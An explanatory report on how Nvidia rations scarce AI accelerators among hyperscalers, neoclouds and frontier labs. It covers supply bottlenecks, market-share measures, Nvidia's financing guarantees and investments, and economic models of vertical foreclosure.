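# How Nvidia's allocation of scarce AI chips affects concentration, racing and safety agreements among frontier labs

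## What is scarce about AI chips, and who depends on whom?

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. These chips, called accelerators, do many simple calculations at the same time, as AI models require. They grew out of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for computer games. For several years buyers have wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could deliver, so it has had to decide how many each buyer gets and when. This allocation affects which companies can build the most capable AI systems.

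Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, slightly more than twice what it was a year earlier. Data centers, the buildings full of servers where AI models run, accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Direct production costs were only about a quarter of revenue.

### From design to data center

Nvidia is in the middle of a long supply chain. The firms that supply its inputs are upstream, and the cloud providers and AI companies that use its chips are downstream. Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

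The processor is useful for large AI models only if data reach it quickly. This requires high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC also dominates this step. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts the leading firm's share of this work close to 90 percent.

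Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then combine the accelerators with other processors, networking and cooling into racks. The server maker often pays Nvidia, even when the chips are meant for someone else. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) attributed $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue to direct customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and noted that the end customer may be elsewhere. Nvidia's accounts therefore show who pays for the chips more reliably than who uses them.

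Most of the racks go to two kinds of cloud company. Hyperscalers are the largest, and the research group Epoch AI counts five of them among Nvidia's customers: Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for about 9 each, and Oracle for 7 or 8. Epoch inferred these shares from analysts' estimates, capital spending and Nvidia's remarks, because the buyers rarely disclose what they purchase.

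Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. They are growing fast. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company said it expected its neocloud partners to end the year with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 a year before. (The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

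Nvidia reports its sales to hyperscalers separately from its sales to other data center customers. In the quarter to October, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and the other customers for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. Hyperscalers therefore made up 56 percent of these sales. Their share of the available computing power is higher, because they also rent from neoclouds when their own construction falls behind, and Nvidia records those chips as sales to the neoclouds.

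The frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, are at the far end of the chain. Some belong to firms that own large numbers of accelerators: Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on computing power that other firms own, so Nvidia's choices affect them partly through those firms. In Nvidia's August results announcement (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a single lab had been driving construction a year earlier and that several frontier labs were now growing in parallel.

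Nvidia and its customers depend on each other. Labs need Nvidia's hardware, and many of their programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming it. But Nvidia also needs a small number of very large buyers. One direct customer accounted for 16 percent of its revenue in the quarter to July, and several of the biggest buyers are trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Google and Amazon already run large numbers of custom chips, accelerators they design themselves. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Nvidia has invested in, are designing their own as well. Huang replied that such chips often serve one cloud or one task, while Nvidia's run everywhere.

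### What limits output

In August, forecasts from Nvidia's customers implied that demand would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supply. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that by 1 December the growth forecast was 75 percent, and that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said demand still exceeded supply.

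Suppose customers still want twice as much next year as Nvidia sells this year. For every $100 of this year's sales, they will want $200 worth and Nvidia will deliver $175 worth, leaving one-eighth of demand unmet. Revenue for the current year is heading for about $424 billion, so the shortfall would be a little over $100 billion. This estimate is rough. Buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more, which would make the real gap smaller. But part of the 75 percent revenue growth is likely to come from price increases that take effect early in the fiscal year, so the supply of computing hardware will probably grow more slowly than revenue.

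It is harder to tell which step in the supply chain limits output. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, he declined and said the entire chain was stretched. The strain is most visible in memory. Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the quarter ending in January 2027. The shortage has spread beyond AI, and Nvidia blamed high memory prices for weaker sales of its consumer PC chips.

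Nvidia's promises to its suppliers point the same way. They cover components and manufacturing capacity that it has agreed to pay for in advance, and they have grown much faster than its sales:

| Date | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first figure comes from a copy of Nvidia's financial commentary at Boardroom Alpha, the second from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, the next two from Nvidia's quarterly report, and the last from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia changed its label for these commitments during the year, so the early and late figures may not cover exactly the same things, but relabeling is unlikely to explain a rise of more than sevenfold. The July total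 consisted mainly of long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Korean news agency report *Nvidia's Supply Commitments Reach 386 Trillion Won* (Jeong, 2026).

None of this proves that memory is the only limit, or even the tightest one. Memory shortages show up at once in Nvidia's margins because memory makers raise their prices when supplies run short. A packaging plant that kept its prices steady could be just as full without affecting those margins. Designers of competing accelerators also cannot buy the memory that Nvidia has reserved through its contracts, so a memory shortage may protect Nvidia's position even as it limits Nvidia's sales.

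More money cannot fix the shortage within months. Fabricating a wafer takes months and hundreds of steps, followed by packaging, testing and assembly. If existing plants are full, someone has to build another, which takes years, and equip it with machines that few companies supply. In the meantime, manufacturers can gradually raise output by adding equipment and improving yields, the proportion of chips that work. Huang told investors to expect that kind of steady gain during 2027, with no sudden jump.

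A data center also needs land, a grid connection and a shell, the empty building that will hold the servers. Huang said that buyers often have to secure these two or three years ahead. He put the full cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, of which some $40 billion goes to Nvidia for its latest generation of equipment, Vera Rubin. Nvidia warned in its July report that customers without a site or financing may postpone their purchases. A shortage of sites can therefore reduce immediate demand for chips, since buyers with nowhere to install them have less reason to take delivery.

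The supply of accelerators is close to fixed over a few months. In a textbook market, the price would rise until enough buyers gave up. Nvidia mostly sells at something closer to a posted price, which a seller keeps even when orders exceed output. According to its July report, its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs. Nvidia does raise prices, but the coming increase will still leave demand unmet. It therefore has to divide its output by some rule other than price, and some buyers have to wait.

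### How large is Nvidia's share?

Writers often give a single figure for Nvidia's market share, but its meaning depends on whether it measures units, revenue or computing power. Shares by units count an old accelerator and a new one equally, although the new one may do many times the work. Shares by revenue give more weight to expensive chips. Shares by computing power come closest to what matters for training AI, but they rely on estimates of how many chips of each type exist. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up most of the world's AI computing power, with custom chips included in the total. In August Nvidia's management said that its share was growing, though it has an incentive to tell investors so.

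Custom chips cause the most confusion in comparisons of chip supply. Google makes no sale when it uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs), so a count of accelerator sales can omit them, and a count that includes them tends to value them at what Google pays to have them made. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12 to $13 billion in 2025, when Nvidia's data center revenue was around $200 billion. On those figures, Google's chips look like 6 percent of Nvidia's. But about three quarters of Nvidia's revenue is margin over production cost. Valued at cost, Nvidia's output would be about $50 billion, and Google's would be about a quarter of that. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and Google's supplier, Broadcom, earns its own margin. Still, it shows that the choice of measure can change Google's apparent size relative to Nvidia by a factor of four.

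Whether a measure of Nvidia's market share should count TPUs depends on the question. Leaving them out overstates how much a lab inside Google depends on Nvidia, because that lab can use TPUs instead. The omission matters less for a start-up that can only buy what is on sale. The range of chips on sale is also changing, as Epoch AI noted that Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

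The same choice affects the standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), or concentration index. To calculate it, one squares each firm's market share in percent and adds up the results:

Four firms with 25 percent each: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500

Two firms with 90 and 10 percent: 90² + 10² = 8,200

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration, from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculates 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, so Nvidia itself buys from markets with very few sellers.

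The second line is an invented market for accelerators in which one firm sells 90 chips and its rival sells 10. Two large buyers also make 25 equally powerful chips each for their own use. Counting these lowers the leader's share from 90 to 60 percent and the index from 8,200 to 4,200, even though sales are unchanged. A regulator who included them would see a dominant firm with three smaller competitors instead of a near-monopoly.

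Nvidia is large enough to have real discretion over who gets its chips when it cannot fill every order. If it can meet seven eighths of demand next year, and orders divide between hyperscalers and everyone else as sales did in October, it could cut every buyer's order by an eighth. It could also serve the hyperscalers in full, leaving all other buyers, including the neoclouds that some labs rent from, with about 72 percent of what they ordered. Total output is the same in both cases, but the second could leave a lab without a hyperscaler's backing with much less computing power than its rivals. That may change how many labs stay at the frontier, how hard they race one another, and whether they could ever agree to slow down.

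## How does Nvidia decide who gets its chips?

Nvidia says it fills purchase orders first in, first out. Huang described this rule in April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *Jensen Huang* whether Nvidia deliberately divides its scarce chips among many buyers. Huang said Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build, but the customer must place a purchase order to enter the queue.

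Huang allowed one exception. If a customer's data center is not ready, or the customer lacks some other component, Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own production moving. Suppose one buyer orders in January for a site that opens in October, and another orders in March for a site that opens in June. Chips finished in July would sit unused for three months if they went to the first buyer, so Nvidia can send them to the second instead.

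Huang says Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to the price it quotes, however much demand rises. This can benefit a seller that wants repeat customers. Huang also dismissed a popular story that Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison begged for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but "they just had to place an order."

Shilov links the price increase planned for fiscal 2028 to rising costs. The increase fits Huang's account as long as buyers cannot outbid one another. Prices may also differ between buyers. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of chip ownership because it assumes that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer. If so, large buyers get a discount even while they wait in the same queue as other buyers.

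### Support for the neoclouds

Patel said Nvidia had a reputation for dividing chips among the neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure that such companies exist, which he called "fracturing the market." Huang replied that the premise was wrong.

Earlier in the same conversation, though, Huang said that without Nvidia's help CoreWeave would not exist, and Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. Patel asked how this fit with Nvidia's position, as he understood it, that it does not give neoclouds priority just to prop them up. Huang answered that such companies come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need money to get started. His general principle was to do "as much as needed, as little as possible."

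Huang described a similar policy toward the companies that build AI models, saying Nvidia tries to invest in all of them so as not to pick winners. His reason was that Nvidia itself was once one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, its first design was wrong, and anyone choosing likely survivors would have ruled it out.

Some observers, including Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis (not the interviewer), think Nvidia's strategy is to build up neoclouds to offset the hyperscalers, whose custom chips could replace its own. Clark Tang makes this argument at length in *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*. Tang admires the strategy, and he is a partner at the investment firm Altimeter, which may hold shares in the companies discussed.

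He starts with profit margins. A hyperscaler would rather pay a chip-design partner a 25 percent margin than pay Nvidia 75 percent. Hyperscalers also control the relationship with business customers, whose data they already store, and they build at their own pace. Neoclouds have no chips of their own to promote. They accept operating margins of about 20 percent, while hyperscalers expect 35 to 40 percent, and they will take on small or awkward sites that a hyperscaler would refuse. A supplier in Nvidia's position would therefore want neoclouds to grow.

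The strength of this motive depends on the profit margin on custom chips, which Huang disputes. If a chip costs $25 to make, Nvidia charges $100 for it at a margin of 75 percent. At Tang's figure of 25 percent, a custom chip with the same production cost would sell for about $33, and a saving of two thirds would give hyperscalers a strong reason to leave Nvidia. But Huang told Patel that the firms that help design custom chips earn margins of about 65 percent, which would put the price at about $71. That saving of 29 percent would give hyperscalers only a modest reason to leave, and it would disappear if the custom chip did a third less work.

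Huang's account of Anthropic somewhat supports the strategic reading. Google and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic early on, and in return Anthropic used their computing power. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's failure to do the same was a mistake he would not repeat. He evidently believes that a supplier can determine whose chips a lab uses by investing in it. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* reports the investment research firm PitchBook's view that Nvidia funds several labs because it does not mind which one wins as long as they all buy its GPUs.

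The two readings are closer than they sound in the argument between Huang and his interviewer, because Nvidia could fill orders strictly in the order it receives them and still have a large influence on who is able to place one.

### Ways to steer chips without breaking the queue

Huang's rule depends on when a buyer orders and when its site is ready. Nvidia can affect both.

Nvidia first has to judge which customers' forecasts to believe, because it commits to its own supplies years ahead. If it plans around one customer's forecast and discounts another's, the second customer may later find few chips left to order. No public evidence shows Nvidia doing this to disadvantage anyone, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

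Early access matters because each new generation of chips does far more work than the last. Nvidia's help with using the chips matters too. Huang told Patel that Nvidia assigns a huge number of engineers to the AI labs, and that their work often makes a model run 1.5 to 3 times as fast. With a 1.5-times speedup, a lab with 100,000 accelerators can do as much of the affected work as a lab with 150,000 and no speedup. Huang's rule for orders does not cover these engineers, whose time is also scarce.

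Nvidia's credit terms can favor either established companies or their smaller rivals. According to its report for the quarter to July, customers generally pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia has given some buyers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. These longer terms suit established companies better than young neoclouds, so they do not fit a policy of building up the hyperscalers' smaller rivals.

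The neoclouds get other kinds of help, which they need because their interest costs are high. In the quarter that CoreWeave reported in August, its operations lost only $49 million, but it paid $640 million in interest, according to TechSpot. By October, investors were demanding a yield of more than 15 percent on its bonds, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Michael Parekh (2026) on Nvidia's support for neoclouds. Cheaper borrowing can determine whether such a company can afford another data center.

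Nvidia reduces these costs by buying shares in neoclouds, which pays for the part of a project that lenders will not finance. It also guarantees leases, promising to pay the landlord if the neocloud defaults, so landlords are more willing to provide land, power and a building to a young company. The neocloud can then get a site sooner, and under Huang's rule a ready site can move it ahead of a buyer who ordered earlier.

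The most unusual arrangement is the capacity buy-back, which Nvidia describes in its July report. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing power from it for several years. If the neocloud finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell the computing power to that customer instead. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as others use the capacity, and under certain conditions Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue.

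A buy-back therefore protects the neocloud against having no customers while leaving it free to find better ones. Tang writes that lenders would finance neoclouds' hardware only if a customer had already signed for it, whereas hyperscalers could build ahead of demand with their own money. With Nvidia as a customer of last resort, a neocloud can borrow and place its order before it has found anyone else. This lets it join the queue earlier, but it gets no special treatment there.

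Nvidia chooses whom to support in these ways. Colette Kress told analysts in November that before helping to finance a planned data center, the company looks closely at the customer's strength and at everything the data center needs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). That is a sensible way to lend money, but it also means that Nvidia has already screened some of the buyers in the queue for its chips.

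### The money behind these choices

Reports on Nvidia's financing often lump together money it has spent, promises it may never have to keep, and projects that others might fund. The largest headline numbers tend to come from the last group.

Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025. Based on figures in its quarterly report, its holdings were worth almost $99 billion by July: $47.7 billion in publicly traded companies, $47.9 billion in mostly private ones, and $3.3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure. The private holdings were worth $3.8 billion a year earlier.

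The report gives no breakdown by lab. Patel told Huang that Nvidia had reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang spoke of OpenAI needing an investment on the scale of $30 billion. If these figures are right, Nvidia has supported both labs, but not equally. Patel also cited reports of a $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and a backstop (a promise to cover a shortfall) of up to $6.3 billion.

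OpenAI also benefits from Nvidia's largest guarantee. In August Nvidia agreed to back the leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity that SB Energy, a developer, is building for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. If OpenAI's affiliate defaulted in certain ways, Nvidia would pay defined portions of the rent and power bills, up to a total of $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect in stages as nine phases of construction finish, starting in the fiscal year that ends in January 2029, and it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

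In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. At the price Huang gave for the current generation, about $40 billion per gigawatt, equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $170 billion. The first phase is still years away, so the guarantee will not help OpenAI during the present shortage, but it reserves most of a very large future site for Nvidia.

Nvidia's proposed financing guarantee for an OpenAI data center shrank before the deal was signed. In August, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of as much as $250 billion. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, later described a reduction to less than $120 billion, and Nvidia's July report gives the final limit as $105 billion. Nvidia kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

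By October Nvidia's guarantees of all kinds had reached $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion the previous quarter. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) notes that this is the most Nvidia could owe if its partners defaulted. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

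The sums fall into these groups:

| Arrangement | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Paid |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed, nothing paid |
| Other guarantees | Up to $13 billion | Signed, nothing paid |
| Commitments to neoclouds | $32 billion | Signed |
| Leases Nvidia expects to pass to others | $20 billion (July) | Signed |
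| Further share purchases | $25 billion (July) | Signed, with conditions |
| Investment in OpenAI | Up to $30 billion | Reported |
| Investment in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Reported |
| Investment in CoreWeave | $2 billion | Reported |
| Backstop for CoreWeave | Up to $6.3 billion | Reported |
| Six financing platforms | Over $500 billion, from other investors | Proposed |
| AI partnerships and financing deals | Over $750 billion | Proposed, as reported in August |

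The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some amounts twice. For example, the $58.1 billion probably includes much of the reported investment in the labs, and the CoreWeave backstop may be part of the commitments to neoclouds.

The $500 billion is outside capital that Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR plan to raise for data centers built to Nvidia's designs. Tang thinks this capital would complete a "synthetic hyperscaler" by giving neoclouds that run Nvidia's software and designs access to finance on a hyperscaler's scale. TechSpot notes that the six firms have signed only memorandums of understanding and that nobody has disclosed any committed money. The $750 billion comes from a Bloomberg report cited by Axios, and only part of it would be Nvidia's own money at risk.

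Another widely repeated total appears in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which likens Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand its market beyond the tech giants. Parekh breaks the total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of investment. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of four items in Nvidia's July report: $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site, $3.5 billion of other lease guarantees, $36 billion of buy-backs and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass on. OpenAI is a lab, so most of the total has little to do with neoclouds. Without the guarantee for OpenAI's site, about $67 billion remains, or $47 billion if Nvidia passes the leases on to tenants that aren't neoclouds.

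That is a lot of money, but Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data center equipment to customers other than hyperscalers in the quarter to October alone. Its support, spread over several years, is too small to pay for most of what neoclouds buy. It may matter more by attracting other lenders. In October, *Huang* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had just failed to list on the stock market. If the talks succeed, Nvidia will have kept a buyer in the market after other investors turned it down.

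### Who gets the newest chips?

The two readings lead to different predictions. If CoreWeave and Amazon order the same equipment on the same day for equally ready sites, neither should have an advantage under Nvidia's stated rule. If Nvidia is instead favoring neoclouds to counter the makers of custom chips, CoreWeave should receive its equipment first. The gap should be widest when a chip generation is new and scarce, and close as supply catches up. Microsoft, which relies mainly on Nvidia for AI, should also get better treatment than Amazon or Google.

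Comparing delivery dates alone cannot test this. A neocloud may receive chips early because Nvidia favored it, because it ordered early, or because Nvidia's guarantee helped it get a site ready. The second and third explanations fit Huang's rule, and the third also fits Tang's account.

The most recent case is Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation. Shilov reports that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, less than a fifth of data center revenue. At Huang's price, that is enough for about half a gigawatt. secwatch.observer lists five clouds to which the main Vera Rubin system was shipping: CoreWeave, Nebius, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle's OCI. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that Nvidia has supported, received new equipment alongside companies many times their size, as the strategic reading predicts. Google's inclusion is evidence against the crudest version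 of that reading, in which Nvidia punishes anyone who designs a rival chip. Amazon is missing, but it may have ordered later or had no site ready, and the list may be incomplete. Without quantities or dates, we can't tell how much equipment each cloud received or when.

Nvidia's sales to data center customers other than hyperscalers grew by 195 percent in the year to October, according to secwatch.observer, while its total data center sales grew by 110 percent. This implies that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71 percent and that their share of the total fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent. Epoch AI also found that the hyperscalers' share fell slightly in the quarter to January 2026. Its estimate of their share during 2025 is lower, at just over 55 percent, probably because Nvidia's category includes more companies than the five Epoch counts.

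A shift of 13 percentage points in a year is large, and it is in the direction Tang's argument predicts. But neoclouds may simply have ordered more chips. Hyperscalers may have relied more on custom chips or on capacity rented from neoclouds. The faster-growing group also includes industrial companies and other businesses that are not clouds. Nvidia's revenue would be much the same whether it gave neoclouds priority or only helped more of them place orders.

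Ownership estimates try to trace chips to particular buyers, but they offer only a weak test of the strategic reading. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google each slightly increased their share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, from about 8 percent to 9, even as both expanded their own chip programs. That would count against the strategic reading, but Epoch raised the shares to make its estimates for individual companies match Nvidia's overall totals, without observing the deliveries. The older estimates it builds on are also inconsistent. In August 2024 Bloomberg's analysts thought that Google bought slightly more than Amazon, and by January 2025 they thought the reverse.

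Reporters sometimes uncover orders for chips, but orders are a poor guide to deliveries. Epoch cites reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks of Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. Some of these orders were then cancelled or delayed because of overheating. A buyer who postpones an order may lose its place in the queue, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this from Nvidia choosing to move the buyer back.

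The evidence is thinnest where the two readings differ most. Epoch has no full breakdown of its "Other" category, which includes most neoclouds. Among the leading independent labs, it estimates chip ownership only for xAI, by tracking the company's data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. CoreWeave rents to Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, so chips that Nvidia sends to a neocloud can end up serving a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers also rent out chips. Huang told Patel that most of the Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud serve outside customers.

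A change in Nvidia's financing of its customers could show how much the neoclouds depend on it. In mid-November, while Huang was briefly out of his post, *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Kress was expected to rein in this financing and that Huang had already begun to do so. If Nvidia does cut back and the neoclouds' share of its sales falls, the financing probably accounted for much of that share. If their share holds up, either they can compete without help or they are getting another kind of help, such as priority in the queue. To tell which, an investigator would need to know when the buyer placed each large order, when the site had power, and when the chips arrived. Nvidia should have records of the order and arrival dates, which a competition authority could demand.

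## Why would a monopolist sell to many competing buyers rather than one?

Nvidia sells chips to many companies that compete with one another. It could instead have sold every chip to a single cloud company or lab and taken a share of the profit from an AI monopoly. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly by asking when a supplier would foreclose a firm, meaning deny it an input, or worsen its terms, so that it cannot compete. Their models usually assume that the supplier is a monopolist. Nvidia isn't quite one, because Google and Amazon have their own accelerators, but it comes close for a lab that cannot get those.

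### One monopoly profit

A monopolist rarely gains by extending its power into a neighboring market, though courts and economists once worried that it could profit in both. *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis* (Posner, 1979) explains why. Suppose a company has a patent on a copying machine and also makes its customers buy its ink. Customers care about the total price of a copy. If the company already charges the most profitable price for the machine, an extra charge for ink makes copies too expensive, and the company loses more in sales than it gains from the charge.

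Customers pay for a finished AI service, which requires both chips and a lab's work. A simple model shows how much profit is available. Suppose the labs together sell Q units of the service at a price of P = 1 − Q, so selling more means accepting a lower price. Each unit requires one chip, and there are no other costs. Total revenue is Q × (1 − Q), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when Q and P are both 1/2.

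A monopolist can sell half a unit of chips to one lab for a payment of 1/4. The lab breaks even and the seller gets all the profit in the market, so buying the lab would not increase the seller's profit.

This argument removes one motive for shutting labs out. Rey and Tirole note in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) that the argument also gives a seller reasons to keep several buyers, since competing firms may offer different products or operate more cheaply. If two labs served separate groups of customers, each with the demand curve above, the seller could earn 1/4 from each, so excluding either lab would halve its profit.

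### A promise the seller cannot keep

For labs that sell much the same service, the Chicago argument has a gap because it assumes that the seller can collect the monopoly profit. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) showed that a seller who makes private deals with competing buyers usually can't.

Suppose the seller supplies a quantity of 1/2 to lab A for a payment of 1/4 and promises to supply nobody else. Once A has paid, the seller can still make a deal with lab B. If B receives an extra quantity q, the price of the service falls to 1/2 − q, and B earns q × (1/2 − q). B earns the most when q is 1/4, and will pay up to 1/16 for that quantity. The seller then receives up to 5/16 in total instead of 1/4. But output has risen to 3/4 and the price has fallen to 1/4, so A earns only 1/8 from chips that cost it 1/4. A lab that expects this will refuse the original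 deal.

Dividing the monopoly output evenly does not solve the problem. If A and B each agree to take 1/4 for a payment of 1/8, the seller and B can gain by secretly raising B's quantity to 3/8. B's revenue rises from 8/64 to 9/64, and B and the seller share the gain. A's revenue falls from 8/64 to 6/64, a loss twice as large as their gain.

The temptation ends only when the seller cannot gain by changing one lab's deal while the other's stays the same. If B has quantity b, the seller earns the most by selling (1 − b)/2 to A, and the same rule applies to B. Both conditions hold when each lab gets 1/3. Output is then 2/3, the price is 1/3, and the seller earns 2/9, or about 0.222. It could earn 0.25 by restricting supply, but neither lab would believe its promise to do so.

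The seller earns even less as the number of labs grows. With n identical labs, it earns n/(n + 1)², which is 0.139 for five labs and 0.083 for ten. A monopolist that can make as many chips as it likes therefore has a reason to sell to fewer labs, but Nvidia sells to many.

These results depend on how a lab interprets an unexpected offer. Rey and Tirole assume "passive beliefs", meaning that an unexpected offer does not change a lab's beliefs about its rival's deal. If each lab instead assumed that its rival received the same offer, the seller could supply 1/4 to each and earn the full monopoly profit of 1/4. Rey and Tirole describe experiments by Martin and colleagues in which players' beliefs fell between these two cases. Output stayed near the monopoly level when offers were public and was often higher when they were secret. The commitment problem therefore seems real, but milder than the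 basic model implies.

A monopolist that sells to one buyer is tempted to sell to that buyer's competitors too. It might try to solve this problem with an exclusive contract, but Hart and Tirole give several reasons why this can fail: the buyer may be unable to monitor the seller's shipments, other customers may pass the goods on to a rival, and courts may refuse to enforce the contract. Passing on would be a severe problem for AI chips, because a lab that paid Nvidia for exclusivity could still find its competitors renting the same chips from a cloud provider. Owning a lab would reduce the temptation more directly, because every sale to a competitor would lower the profit of the seller's own lab. A minority stake gives the seller a weaker incentive of the same kind.

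Offering every buyer the same terms can also restore the monopoly profit. In the example, the seller could charge each lab a fixed fee of 1/16 plus 1/4 per chip. Each lab would buy 1/4, and the seller would earn 1/4 in total. Huang's claim that Nvidia keeps to its quoted price would reassure buyers in a similar way, if they believed it. But credit terms, guarantees and investments differ from buyer to buyer, and competitors cannot see most of the details, so the assumption of private deals fits Nvidia reasonably well.

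### What a shortage changes

Now suppose the seller can make only 0.4 units. That is less than the 0.5 it would choose to sell as an unconstrained monopolist, so it sells everything. The price of the service is 0.6 and total revenue is 0.24, however the chips are divided:

All to A: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Uneven split: (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24

Even split: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24

Hart and Tirole analyze this case as "scarce supplies." When capacity is no greater than the monopoly output, the seller has no reason to restrict sales, and excluding a lab does not raise total profit. The limit also makes the seller's promises to Lab A more credible, because the seller has no extra chips with which to flood the market. In this example the seller earns 0.24, about 8 percent more than the 0.222 it would earn from secret deals with two labs and unlimited capacity.

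Whether secret dealing leads to any particular split is a further question. The answer below is an extension of Rey and Tirole's model, not a result of theirs. If A has quantity a and B has quantity b, A's revenue is a × (1 − a − b). One more chip raises that revenue at a rate of 1 − 2a − b. The seller supplies 0.4 in all, so a + b = 0.4, and the rate simplifies to 0.6 − a. The extra chip brings in the market price of 0.6, but it slightly lowers the price of the chips A already has. The same calculation for B gives 0.6 − b:

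| Chips for A | Chips for B | Value of one more to A | Value of one more to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lab with fewer chips will always pay more for the next one because it has less to lose from a lower price. The seller therefore gains by moving chips to that lab until both labs have 0.2.

This prediction is weak because it again relies on passive beliefs. Suppose both labs know that only 0.4 units exist and that the seller will sell them all. Each lab then knows that any chip it turns down will go to its rival, so the market price will be 0.6 either way. Every chip is therefore worth 0.6 to both labs, and the seller earns the same however it divides them. Nvidia publishes its sales and forecasts, which give its customers a fair idea of total supply, so secret dealing is probably not the main reason it spreads its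 chips among them.

A more robust reason to sell to several labs is that they differ, so each serves some customers better than its rival would. If an extra unit from A lowers B's price by only half as much as it lowers A's own, splitting the 0.4 units evenly brings in 0.28, while giving them all to one lab still brings in 0.24.

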